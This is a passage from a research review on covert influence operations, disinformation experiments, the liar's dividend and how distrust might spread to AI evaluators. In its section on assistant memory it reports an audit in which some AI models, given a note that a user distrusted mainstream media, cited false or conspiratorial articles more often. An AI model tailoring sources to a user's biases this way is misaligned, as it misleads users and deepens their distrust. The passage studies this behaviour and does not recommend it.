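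The operation continued, and CheckFirst's third *Operation Overload* report counted over 700 targeted emails and nearly 600 unique pieces of falsified content since September 2024. But SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, which covers south-eastern Europe, found that the operation's impact on fact-checkers had "significantly waned". Many had learned to recognise the emails as spam and passed examples on to CheckFirst.

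The operation, also known as Matryoshka, has since concentrated on elections. Meyer's *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (2026) described how it had targeted German state elections since June 2026. In November it turned to Spain, according to The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026). Its videos there imitated reports by major media and claimed that aid to Ukraine and sanctions on Russia were ruining European economies, and that elections could not improve matters. The bots seem to have used doubt about elections more to promote fairly specific political goals than to make people give up, since they also proposed that Spain leave the European Union and lift its sanctions on Russia, and even that Catalonia secede.

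Operators can also create doubt by exaggerating their own power. Facebook's threat report *The State of Influence Operations 2017–2020* (2021) calls this perception hacking. Just before the 2018 US midterm elections, people who said they were the Internet Research Agency announced that they were running thousands of fake accounts and could sway the results. As proof, they posted a website that listed about a hundred recently created Instagram accounts. Anyone who believed the claim had reason to doubt the election, even if the accounts had persuaded nobody.

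Some operators probably also exaggerate to their employers. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that Russian operatives had taken credit for events they did not cause. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation of a Russian team that publishes fakes under the names of real foreign news outlets, quotes the line "Our narratives are embedded in the worldview of Western citizens" in a heading. Such claims are poor evidence of results. Internal documents are better evidence of aims, but a contractor still has reason to write down whatever aim the client is paying for.

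### What researchers have measured

Colley, Granelli and Althuis (2020), in *Disinformation's Societal Impact*, distinguished four effects of disinformation: it can spread, change attitudes, change behaviour, or do wider damage such as lowering trust in institutions. The wider the effect, the harder it is to demonstrate, so much of the research measures only spread. They saw extensive evidence that Russia puts out many conflicting accounts of events, but thought it far harder to show that this makes people withdraw from politics. They noted that political engagement in Britain had risen steadily during the twenty-first century while disinformation campaigns became more prominent.

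The best-known study of the Internet Research Agency's effects is Eady and colleagues' *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (2023). They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during 2016 and identified which of the agency's posts could have appeared in each user's feed. Only 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures, which were concentrated among users who strongly identified as Republicans. Posts from ordinary news organisations and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

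This is good evidence that these accounts did not swing many votes. It is much weaker evidence about distrust, because the study measured voting and positions on issues but did not measure whether people had stopped trusting the press, scientists or officials. The agency's stated goal was distrust of the political system, and the study leaves open whether it achieved that. The people most exposed were also committed partisans, who may have had little trust in the other side to lose.

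Propaganda has had measurable effects where people watched a lot of it. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) compared places in Ukraine near the Russian border that could receive Russian analogue television with similar places that could not. Reception depended partly on terrain, so this was closer to an experiment than comparing people who chose to watch with people who did not. In the 2014 elections, places with reception voted more for pro-Russian parties and candidates. The broadcasts mostly persuaded people who already leaned towards Russia, and had little success persuading those who leaned towards the West.

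Russian television was open propaganda rather than an influence operation, and Peisakhin and Rozenas measured votes, not general trust. Still, support moved towards the side that the broadcasts favoured. If the broadcasts had mainly spread confusion, one would expect viewers to have stayed at home or scattered their votes.

An experiment on RT, a Russian state broadcaster with the slogan "Question More", supports the same conclusion, because exposure to RT changed a particular opinion about foreign policy. Carter and Carter (2021), in *Questioning More*, found that it made Americans 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to want their country to withdraw from its role as a cooperative global leader, but had no effect on their views of domestic politics or of the Russian government.

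Newer research has focused on how much propaganda AI can produce and what harm it might do. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) studied a Russian-linked website that started using one of OpenAI's language models in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This experiment, too, measured belief in particular claims rather than general distrust.

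In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) assessed 112 false or misleading items that involved or may have involved AI, all checked by the British charity Full Fact between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 66 of the items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people had believed the claim and in 19 because the subject didn't matter. But they also judged 94 of the 112 to be substantively false or misleading, and argued that these "added to reasons for the public to distrust information". That is a reasonable worry, but they rated each item's potential for harm and did not measure whether anybody's trust fell.

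People also see less false content than the alarm about it might suggest, although estimates vary a lot with the method. Scharfbillig and colleagues estimate that misinformation makes up around 1% to 10% of the civic and news content people consume online, and between 10% and 30% on contentious subjects such as climate, health and the war in Ukraine. These figures cover misinformation from every source, so covert operations must account for a smaller share.

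### Operations about AI, and operations that use it

By 2026, some influence operations were about AI policy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned, both probably run from China. OpenAI called the first group the "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote their prompts in Chinese, posed as Americans, and asked for English comments and cartoons blaming AI data centres for higher household electricity bills. Accounts on X posted the results with links to real news stories about electricity prices.

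This campaign misled people about who was speaking, but its message was not obviously false. One of its comic strips drew on a legitimate regional newspaper's reporting about the auctions in which a grid operator buys generating capacity. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity.

The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American trade and technology policy. OpenAI linked it to other accounts on X that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been compromised. The claim attacked trust in an AI developer, but it was a specific falsehood about one company, and it attracted almost no attention. As OpenAI described them, neither campaign targeted the evaluators or auditors who check AI systems.

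OpenAI needs data centres and was itself a target, so it could be tempted to make its opponents look foreign. This makes its finding that the Bandwagon campaign was ineffective more credible than a claim of great influence would have been. The company still considered both campaigns significant for what they revealed about Chinese intentions, but outsiders can't easily check that judgment because the banned accounts' prompts are not public.

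Three other operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 used AI and were mostly about foreign policy, but they imitated the kinds of institution that people rely on to check claims. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a campaign promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. Its website featured research papers, famous experts and an index of national sovereignty that favored Russia. OpenAI sampled 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

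Fortune (2026) reported that one listed author had not known the site was using her name, and that other listed experts had died before the institute existed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wrote that none of the council's experts whom the institute listed had heard of it. Meta said the operators had also tried to place fake papers by fictitious authors on real academic platforms. The institute rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank.

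In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more false fronts. One was the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America with a fictitious leader, Mia Clark, after whom the operation was named "Dark Clark". The centre's staff apparently did honest research without knowing that Russians were in charge, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The same operators made fake audio recordings, including one about an imminent water shut-off in La Paz, which led the Bolivian government to issue a denial. They also said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement had sided with the Nazis. NPR reported that one such event took place, and news of it prompted a far-right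 Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's admirers.

The other operation, "Bogus Bylines", came from Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran, with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments.

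OpenAI rates such operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an operation travels beyond the accounts that start it.

| Operation | Apparent origin | Main subject | Reach, as OpenAI judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | China | Electricity costs of AI data centres | No meaningful breakout; no category given |
| Tech and Tariffs | China | US technology and trade policy | 1 |
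| International Burke Institute | Russia | Sovereignty, Ukraine, the West | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines | Iran | The US–Iran war | 4 |
| Dark Clark | Russia | Ukraine, Latin American politics | 5 |

Few of the influence operations that OpenAI tracks score above 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). Operations that placed stories in established media reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

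The scale measures reach, so even a score of 5 is not evidence that anyone became more distrustful. Scores can also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI treated fact-checks and official denials as signs that Dark Clark had reached a wider audience. The operators of Operation Overload seem to have wanted fact-checks, among other things. Someone who debunks a minor fake can therefore both help the operator and raise the operation's score.

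Most false fronts also depend on people trusting the kind of institution they imitate. An operator gains nothing by copying 34 academic articles if nobody respects academic work. Distrust may come afterwards, when readers learn from an exposure that a research institute with famous names on its website can be fake. Someone who hears about the Burke Institute might check the next unfamiliar institute more carefully, which would be an improvement, or might dismiss all unfamiliar institutes. None of these accounts measured which reaction was more common.

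Suspicion also extends beyond foreign governments. Tom's Hardware reported that *The Wire by Acutus*, an automated news site linked to a political spending group tied to OpenAI, had published 94 articles since late December and had used bots with fake bylines to ask real people for quotes. The Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the site after one of those requests aroused suspicion. A detection tool classed 69% of the articles as entirely machine-generated, though such tools make mistakes. Fake journalists in the AI debate give sources good reason to be wary of unfamiliar reporters.

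### The charge that critics are a "psy-op"

The Bandwagon campaign found almost no audience, but news of it reached far more people. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) accurately said in its opening that the accounts had "sought to stir up" opposition, but the word "fuel" in the headline implies that they succeeded. An article published by AEI, a conservative American think tank, cited OpenAI's report as evidence that China was an "extraordinarily influential force" in the American debate, although OpenAI had found very little sign that the campaign had any influence.

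The domestic opposition was far larger than the campaign. The Next Web (2026) cited an estimate by Data Center Watch that local opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025.

By late August, prominent Americans were describing that opposition as a foreign plot. Siegel (2026) collected several of their statements in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that "the datacenter discourse is a documented psyop". The word is short for "psychological operation", a military term that people online now apply to almost any message they think is insincere. In September, President Trump declared that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. Others made the same charge against people who warn about AI itself. Elon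 Musk applied it to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, took it as a sign that somebody had manufactured the American campaign that China had no similar "doomer" groups.

Sacks's argument is weak, because China's government restricts most independent activism, so we would expect no such groups there whether or not the American ones were sincere. Tan's word "documented" is better chosen, since covert Chinese posting about data centres did exist. But the documents do not support extending that finding to the whole debate. Suppose covert accounts wrote 20 out of 10,000 posts against a data centre. A reader who learns this should discount those 20 posts and treat the other 9,980 as before. Whether the data centre raises electricity bills is a separate question, which people can answer by checking prices and contracts.

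The charge discredits everyone only if listeners believe that the operation also controls people who merely share its position. A real operation encourages this belief, which is a form of common-cause distrust, because residents who complain about their bills cannot easily prove that nobody in China prompted them.

Chinese commentators made similar charges in the other direction. On August 30, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV argued that nobody would see American efforts to rein in other countries' "dangerous capabilities" as sincere while American companies escaped real scrutiny at home. After Amodei published an essay on pacing AI development, the state-owned *Global Times* wrote of a "hidden agenda" to hold back Chinese AI, and a foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fearmongering". Real scrutiny of American companies could answer the CCTV-affiliated account's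 objection, but the allegation of a hidden agenda came with no test that could disprove it.

Siegel compares this with the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s, which wanted to halt the growth of nuclear arsenals. In October 1982, President Reagan said people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement's many sincere supporters. A Soviet-backed body, the World Peace Council, did fund some Western peace groups. But the House Intelligence Committee said through its chairman that Soviet agents had "no significant influence" on the movement. The suspicion also did not prevent verification. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites.

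Siegel blames the present charges on a gap in information. People have to judge AI companies' claims without an agreed source that is fully independent of those companies. This explanation is plausible, though people could accuse a new source too, as Bass accused METR.

### The reaction, or slow harm

One reading of this evidence is that influence operations matter mainly because of how people react to them. Eady and colleagues suggested that the Russian campaign of 2016 may have had its greatest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Perception hacking relies on the same reaction. The data-centre case fits this reading well, since the accounts reached hardly anyone, while a president and several well-known executives spread the idea of a foreign plot to very large audiences. On this view, a company or government that exposes an operation should state its reach as prominently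 as its existence, and those who report on the operation are the people most able to limit the harm.

However, nobody in these cases measured whether the talk of psy-ops made people trust opponents of data centres less, let alone whether it made them distrust evaluators. The accusers also had their own reasons to attack these critics, and might have called them foreign agents even if no Chinese account had ever posted. Politicians can make this accusation without an online influence operation to point to, as Reagan did decades before social media.

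The other reading is that low reach figures miss slow, cumulative harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues count repeated exposure to similar false claims as a route to harm, even where a single item does little. Scharfbillig and colleagues describe feedback loops in which online content and people's existing attitudes reinforce one another. The limits of surveys give this view some support. In a survey of 1,500 people, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a set of campaigns that lowered trust by half a point a year would go unnoticed for several years but lower it by five points in a decade. Ukrainian viewers could watch Russian television at home every day, which may partly explain why it changed votes when Russian posts on Twitter apparently did not.

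But an effect too slow to detect is also hard to separate from the effects of scandals, recessions or bad government. Operators keep running these campaigns, but that isn't good evidence that they work, since contractors who overstate their results can keep getting paid for work that achieves little. For AI, the documented reaction is so far much larger than any documented direct effect, which favours the first reading without refuting the second. A study with the Ukrainian design could test for slow harm if it also measured trust in several unrelated sources, such as doctors, weather forecasters and safety inspectors. If exposure lowered trust only in the sources the propaganda attacked, it would be spreading ordinary, targeted distrust. If trust in weather forecasters fell too, that would suggest the distrust was general, which would be much more worrying.

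## Do falsehoods and warnings make people doubt true information?

Studies of influence operations rarely measure trust, and when trust falls in real life, it usually has several possible causes. Experiments can test one cause at a time. Researchers typically show some people false news, or a warning about false news, and show others something neutral. They then ask everyone to judge true and false claims, and sometimes also how much they trust journalists, scientists or politicians. A person's trust in journalists can fall without any change in how they judge particular stories, or the reverse, so it matters which one a study measured.

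### How people judge news to begin with

Most people can tell true news from false news fairly well, though they err slightly towards doubt. Pfänder and Altay found this by pooling 303 measurements from 67 papers, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. The bias towards doubt was 0.32 standard deviations.

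On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), participants in the raw data rated true news 0.60 and false news 0.36 on average. Perfect ratings would have been 1 and 0, so participants were 0.40 too low on true news and 0.36 too high on false news. The lean is the difference between these two errors, which is 0.04 towards doubt. Of the 42,074 participants for whom Pfänder and Altay had individual answers, 59% leaned towards doubt and 35% towards belief.

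This lean towards disbelief may depend on the kind of headline that researchers usually choose. Nearly all the experiments used false headlines that fact-checkers such as Snopes or PolitiFact had already debunked. If fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are plainly wrong, participants will make few mistakes about false news, and their mistakes about true news will look large by comparison. Three studies instead collected headlines from news outlets as they appeared, and fact-checkers or the researchers judged them at about the same time as the participants did. The 10,170 participants in those studies, all in the United States, were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards belief.

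The lean towards doubt also varied with presentation and politics. It was 0.23 for bare headlines, but 0.56 for headlines with a picture and an opening line, as on Facebook. Participants showed no lean towards doubt for stories that suited their politics, but a lean of 0.58 for stories that didn't. Someone with generalized distrust would doubt both kinds, so this looks more like partisan doubt. The data come mostly from rich countries, with only 6% of participants in Asia and 2% in Africa.

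### What false news does to trust

A campaign that floods people with falsehoods might make them distrust news in general. Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) tested this in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, which reports two experiments with 2,735 Americans. Each participant rated about 18 headlines, of which 17% to 83% were false, depending on the group. The more false headlines people saw, the less they said they trusted the news. But seeing more false headlines didn't change how accurate they rated individual headlines to be, or make them worse at telling true from false.

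According to signal-detection theory, someone who sees many false reports should require stronger evidence before believing any report. These participants said they trusted the news less, but they apparently kept judging headlines by the same standard, even when about 15 of their 18 headlines were false.

That result is somewhat uncertain. The 2023 preprint of the same research reported that more false news made people more sceptical, and that they mistook more true stories for false ones. The published version dropped this finding, and the end of its title changed from "Fuels Skepticism in News Judgment" to "Fuels Overconfidence". The published version is the better guide, but the change suggests that any effect on how people judge headlines is so small that whether it appears depends on how the data are analysed.

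In both versions, people who saw more false news overestimated their own ability to spot it by a larger margin. This could matter for AI verification, because someone confident in their own judgment has less reason to listen to an evaluator, but these experiments did not test that.

Records of people's web browsing, by contrast, link fake news to lower trust in the media. *Misinformation in action* (Ognyanova, Lazer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 3,000 Americans shortly before and after the November 2018 midterm elections, 227 of whom agreed to have their browsing recorded in between. Visiting at least one fake news site predicted a 5% drop in trust in the media, after accounting for each person's initial trust.

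However, visiting such a site also predicted a 4% rise in trust in political institutions and an 8% rise in trust in Congress. Most of the sites leaned to the right, and Republicans then controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. Strong liberals who visited these sites trusted political institutions less, while moderates and conservatives who visited them trusted those institutions more. This pattern fits better with readers moving their trust from the media to politicians the sites supported than with fake news making people doubt everybody.

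*“Fake news” may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims* (Guess and colleagues, 2020) used browsing records and an experiment to study whether fake news lowers people's opinion of the media. In the records, Americans who visited untrustworthy sites had a lower opinion of the media, but such records cannot easily show whether the distrust or the fake news came first. In the experiment, the researchers chose at random who would read a false political article. One article claimed that the financier George Soros was sponsoring a caravan of migrants, and another that Donald Trump's son-in-law had played a part in the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Readers became more likely to believe the article's main claim, but their opinion of the media did not change. Guess and colleagues suggest that people may visit untrustworthy sites because they already distrust the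 media.

A single article is very little exposure, though. A programming error also gave every participant a media literacy lesson beforehand, which may have made the articles less effective.

The same split appeared in *(Media Attention to) Misinformation can Undermine Trust in Scientists*, which is closer to the case of AI evaluators because it concerns trust in experts. In an experiment with 1,670 Americans, both misinformation and news coverage of misinformation increased false beliefs, but neither lowered trust. Among 804 people whose browsing the researchers tracked, visits to untrustworthy sites and exposure to news about misinformation both predicted lower trust in scientists. Months of reading may lower trust in a way that a short experiment cannot, or people who are losing trust in scientists may choose to read different things.

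### What warnings do

Warnings about false claims could spread doubt more widely than the claims do, because they reach people who would never have seen the false claims and come from sources those people respect. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested this with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant in the main groups saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, then rated several true and false claims.

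The posts were of three types, each with a usual version and an alternative that the researchers hoped would do less damage. The usual fact-checks focused on the person who had made a false claim, and the alternative ones on the claim itself. The usual media-literacy tips explained how to spot fake news, and the alternative ones how to spot biased news. The usual news stories about misinformation didn't mention that most people see little of it, and the alternative ones did.

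The table shows how much each kind of post changed participants' average rating of claims in the United States and Poland. A dash means the change was small enough to be due to chance.

| Posts | US: false claims | US: true claims | Poland: false claims | Poland: true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check of the speaker | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check of the claim | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
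| Tips on fake news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips on bias | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| News about misinformation, no context | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
| News about misinformation, with context | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

Most of the posts made people doubt true claims as well as, or instead of, false ones. The improved versions were no better on the whole. More than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed the difference between the versions, but the results were similar among those who passed.

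Hong Kong was an exception. The results there pointed in the same direction, but none of the posts had a clear effect on belief in true claims. Hoes and colleagues offer two explanations. Their Hong Kong sample was younger and may have had more experience with misinformation, and political opinions in the city had been stable for years.

Whether such a warning does more good than harm depends on how much false information people meet. In the United States, a fact-check of the speaker lowered belief in false claims about three times as much as belief in true ones. If both kinds of error matter equally, and the effect carries over to everything a person reads, the fact-check makes their beliefs more accurate only if more than about 23% of what they read is false. For a news story that reports on misinformation without giving context, the figure is about 47%. Scharfbillig and colleagues estimate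 that the actual share is at most about 10% for news in general and 30% for contentious subjects. The fact-check might therefore be worthwhile on a contentious subject, but the news story would not be. The answer changes if believing a particular falsehood is unusually dangerous.

Even so, most of the posts did not change people's trust in the media, scientists or other institutions. Altay and colleagues found the reverse, as trust in the news fell but judgments of headlines stayed the same. Neither experiment produced generalized distrust in the full sense, in which people lose trust in institutions and also stop believing what those institutions report. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed their American participants again a week later, all the effects of the posts had disappeared.

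Warnings that teach a skill seem to do less damage. In psychological inoculation, people learn to recognise common manipulation tricks before they encounter them, usually through a short game or video. Simchon and colleagues re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without increasing response bias. Two of the co-authors, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, are not neutral, since they have promoted inoculation for years, but this kind of analysis would have clearly shown if inoculation simply made people cynical.

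In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on inoculation as mixed. They cite a 2023 re-analysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, which found that inoculation games made people more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. In another trial, inoculation helped only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy.

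Guo and colleagues also ran their own test with 749 American adults. Some read a briefing on 13 groups of persuasion strategies that appear in false claims, such as appeals to fear or authority, along with a reminder that persuasive language does not make a claim false. Everyone then rated seven true claims and 13 false ones from 1 to 7.

The briefing did not make people doubt true claims. Average belief in those claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in every group, including the one that got no briefing. But the average gain in discernment was small enough to be due to chance, and there was a clearer gain only on subjects that participants said they did not know well. People who had to read about the strategies were also less likely to finish the experiment, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to learn.

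The reminder may be more important than it looks. Guo and colleagues gave the same briefings to AI models told to answer as if they were particular Americans. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got the list of strategies without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false ones did not fall. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher and false claims lower. The researchers did not detect the same problem in people. Still, a lesson about manipulation could teach people that anything persuasive is a lie, which could lead them to doubt true warnings about AI systems, since these often appeal to both fear and authority.

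News coverage of misinformation can also increase trust in some sources. In 2019 the political scientist Emily Thorson divided 3,507 Americans into three groups and showed one group headlines about misinformation, another headlines about elections, and the third no headlines. People who read about misinformation thought it was more common, but they trusted the media slightly more, by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale. Their trust in politics did not change.

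A second experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 2,118 people, helps to explain why. Researchers reminded some participants of recent news stories about misinformation before asking which media they trusted. The reminder lowered trust in news on social media and raised trust in printed newspapers. Participants' estimate of how much print news was misinformation fell from 30.3% to 27.6%. They seem to have taken the stories as a reason to prefer sources with editors and fact-checkers. This helps evaluators, as long as the public sees them as careful sources too.

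Thorson's results are compatible with those of Hoes and colleagues, because reading about misinformation can make someone trust newspapers a little more and also make them warier of unfamiliar claims that aren't attributed to a newspaper.

### The liar's dividend

The existence of fakes can also help people who want to deny something real. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. For example, when Amnesty International published a damning report on Syria, President Bashar al-Assad replied, "You can forge anything these days", which did not require him to show that anything in the report was forged.

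Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw an invented reply in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version of the reply appealed to general uncertainty about what is true these days. The other blamed the politician's opponents and called on supporters to rally.

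Both replies worked against written reports. In the two experiments that compared text with video, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.19 and 0.24 standard deviations, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.15 and 0.21. In the first of these experiments, about 44% of people opposed the politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician gave either reply. Casting general doubt therefore helped the politician at least as much as blaming particular opponents.

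Video was much harder to deny. The appeal to uncertainty did not help against video in either experiment, and blaming opponents helped only in the second, just after the 2022 midterm elections. The false denials also did not make people trust the media less in general. A liar can therefore benefit from doubts that people already have without adding to them. In another experiment, a fact-check removed the benefit.

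Evaluators mostly publish their findings as text, the form that Schiff and colleagues found easiest to deny. They tested only politicians, but if their results carry over to companies, a developer might benefit from calling a written report fake yet fail to dismiss a recording of its model misbehaving. Their fact-check result suggests that a second evaluator might remove that benefit by confirming the report.

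The protection video offers may not last. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read that the politician had either apologised or called the video a deepfake (a fake made with AI). On a seven-point scale, those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after an apology. They were also more likely to think the video was manipulated. As in the American experiments, the false claim did not directly lower trust in the media.

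This comparison exaggerates the liar's dividend, because a politician who apologises has admitted to being drunk at work. Much of the gap may come from the harm done by the apology rather than any benefit from the lie. The researchers' own analysis supports this reading, since belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. Most participants were students who had probably never heard of the foreign politicians in the footage. However, the experiment took place in early 2024, and AI-generated video has improved greatly since then, so people may now find the excuse more believable.

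Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Sudan, where the army has been at war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023, and both sides spread false claims online. In a case from that year, studied by Mohamed (2025) in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a genuine leaked recording of a conversation was made by AI. Of 105 popular comments under his statement, 91.4% expressed distrust and only 1.9% accepted the excuse. Many commenters argued that no AI could have produced the inside jokes and overlapping voices.

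A rumour that Hemedti, the commander of the Rapid Support Forces, had died was far more successful. Supporters of the army dismissed later footage of him as AI-generated, and some suggested that it showed a twin or even a humanoid robot. Mohamed cites a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, of 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after the rumour began. Only 52.6% believed it was real, and the rest doubted it or were unsure.

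The difference probably comes from what people wanted to be true. Few of the commenters wanted to save Ardol's reputation, but many Sudanese hoped that Hemedti was dead. A real deepfake in the same study fits this explanation. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a fabricated recording of the army's leader, and 82.1% of 106 popular comments expressed distrust. Only about a tenth of the reasons commenters gave involved AI. More often, they objected to the presenter or to the politics of the post, and some accepted the recording as real but defended what it seemed to show.

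These samples are small, and Mohamed chose the comments with the most likes, which favours popular jokes and opinions. But the pattern suggests that people used the possibility of AI fakery selectively, to reject evidence they disliked. Someone trying to discredit a finding about an AI system would therefore have the most success with people who already hoped the finding was wrong, such as the system's enthusiastic users.

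### Distrust in an AI assistant's memory

People increasingly get their news through AI assistants, many of which keep notes about their users. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested whether a note about a user's distrust changes which sources an assistant cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions about the 2026 American midterm elections. For each question, every model received the same ten search results, one of which promoted a false claim or a conspiracy theory.

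In some trials, the assistant's memory contained a note that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. On average, the note raised the share of answers that cited the false or conspiratorial article by 6.3 percentage points. It also moved the first few citations towards right-leaning publishers, about as much as a note that the user was a Republican did.

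Most of the 6.3 points came from one model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cited the dubious articles in 54% of its answers with the note, up from 24% without it. Claude Fable 5.1's rate rose from 6% to 20%, but that change could be due to chance, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell from 26% to 20%. The three OpenAI models never cited these articles. The note also combined distrust of newspapers with interest in an election theory, and that interest could be a reason to cite an article about the theory even if the user trusted every newspaper. An assistant may also cite a source to criticise it.

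The audit still suggests how distrust could sustain itself. An assistant that adapts to a user's distrust of the media may show them more dubious articles, and the user may never learn that it has adapted. An assistant with a note that a user distrusts AI evaluators might similarly cite evaluators' reports less often, but the audit included no questions about them.

### Cause or symptom?

Researchers disagree about how much of this distrust misinformation causes. Ecker and colleagues regard misinformation as a cause of harm. Sacha Altay, who co-wrote two of the studies described above, and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier see it more as a symptom of distrust. In their view, people who already mistrust institutions seek out and accept claims that fit their mistrust.

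The case for harm starts with the most consistent experimental result, that people who read a false claim become more likely to believe it. Such beliefs can have serious consequences even if few people hold them. Hoes and colleagues mention two common examples. Many people blame the storming of the US Capitol on the false claim that the 2020 American presidential election was rigged, and false claims about COVID-19 vaccines may have led some communities to refuse them. Studies of fake news websites may also underestimate the problem, because politicians can spread false claims through speeches that reputable newspapers report.

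The case for calling misinformation a symptom of distrust rests on how few people see much of it, and on the different results from experiments and browsing records. Guess and colleagues picked people at random to read a false article, and reading it did not lower their trust in the media. People who had chosen to visit sites that publish such articles already had less trust. Self-selection explains both findings. It also explains why misinformation is so often partisan, since its readers are looking for support for what they already think.

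But neither side can explain all the evidence. Ognyanova and colleagues accounted for people's earlier trust in the media and still found lower trust among those who had visited fake news sites. This makes it less likely that the visitors simply started out distrustful, although their trust may already have been falling for some other reason. Altay's own experiments are also hard for the symptom view to explain, because the researchers decided how many false headlines each group saw, and trust still fell as the number rose. Those who stress harm, however, have to explain why visitors to fake news sites came to trust Congress more.

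The most plausible reading is that misinformation causes specific false beliefs but has little effect on general trust at the levels most people encounter. The two views also differ partly over how much misinformation people see. An experiment in which 83% of headlines are false is unlike ordinary life, but it may resemble what a person sees during a determined campaign on one subject, such as the safety of a new AI model.

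The answer affects how best to protect evaluators. If false stories cause people to distrust evaluators, then removing or rebutting those stories should help. If people believe the stories because they already distrust evaluators, rebuttals will do little, and evaluators would gain more from addressing the cause of that distrust. For example, Gyges criticised METR for sharing a research centre with staff from AI companies, and rebutting an unrelated rumour about METR would not have answered that complaint.

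### Lasting effects and technical findings

A campaign against evaluators would presumably last months or years, but none of these studies exposed people to falsehoods or warnings for that long. The effects that Hoes and colleagues measured were gone within a week, so a single warning may do little lasting harm. Daily warnings could renew the doubt before it fades, or people could get used to them and stop reacting. Browsing records cover longer periods but cannot establish cause and effect.

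Participants in these studies judged headlines, political claims and scandals, which most adults can compare with things they already know. None of them judged a technical finding. Pfänder and Altay found no clear difference between experiments that showed a headline's source and those that did not, so participants seem to have relied mainly on the content.

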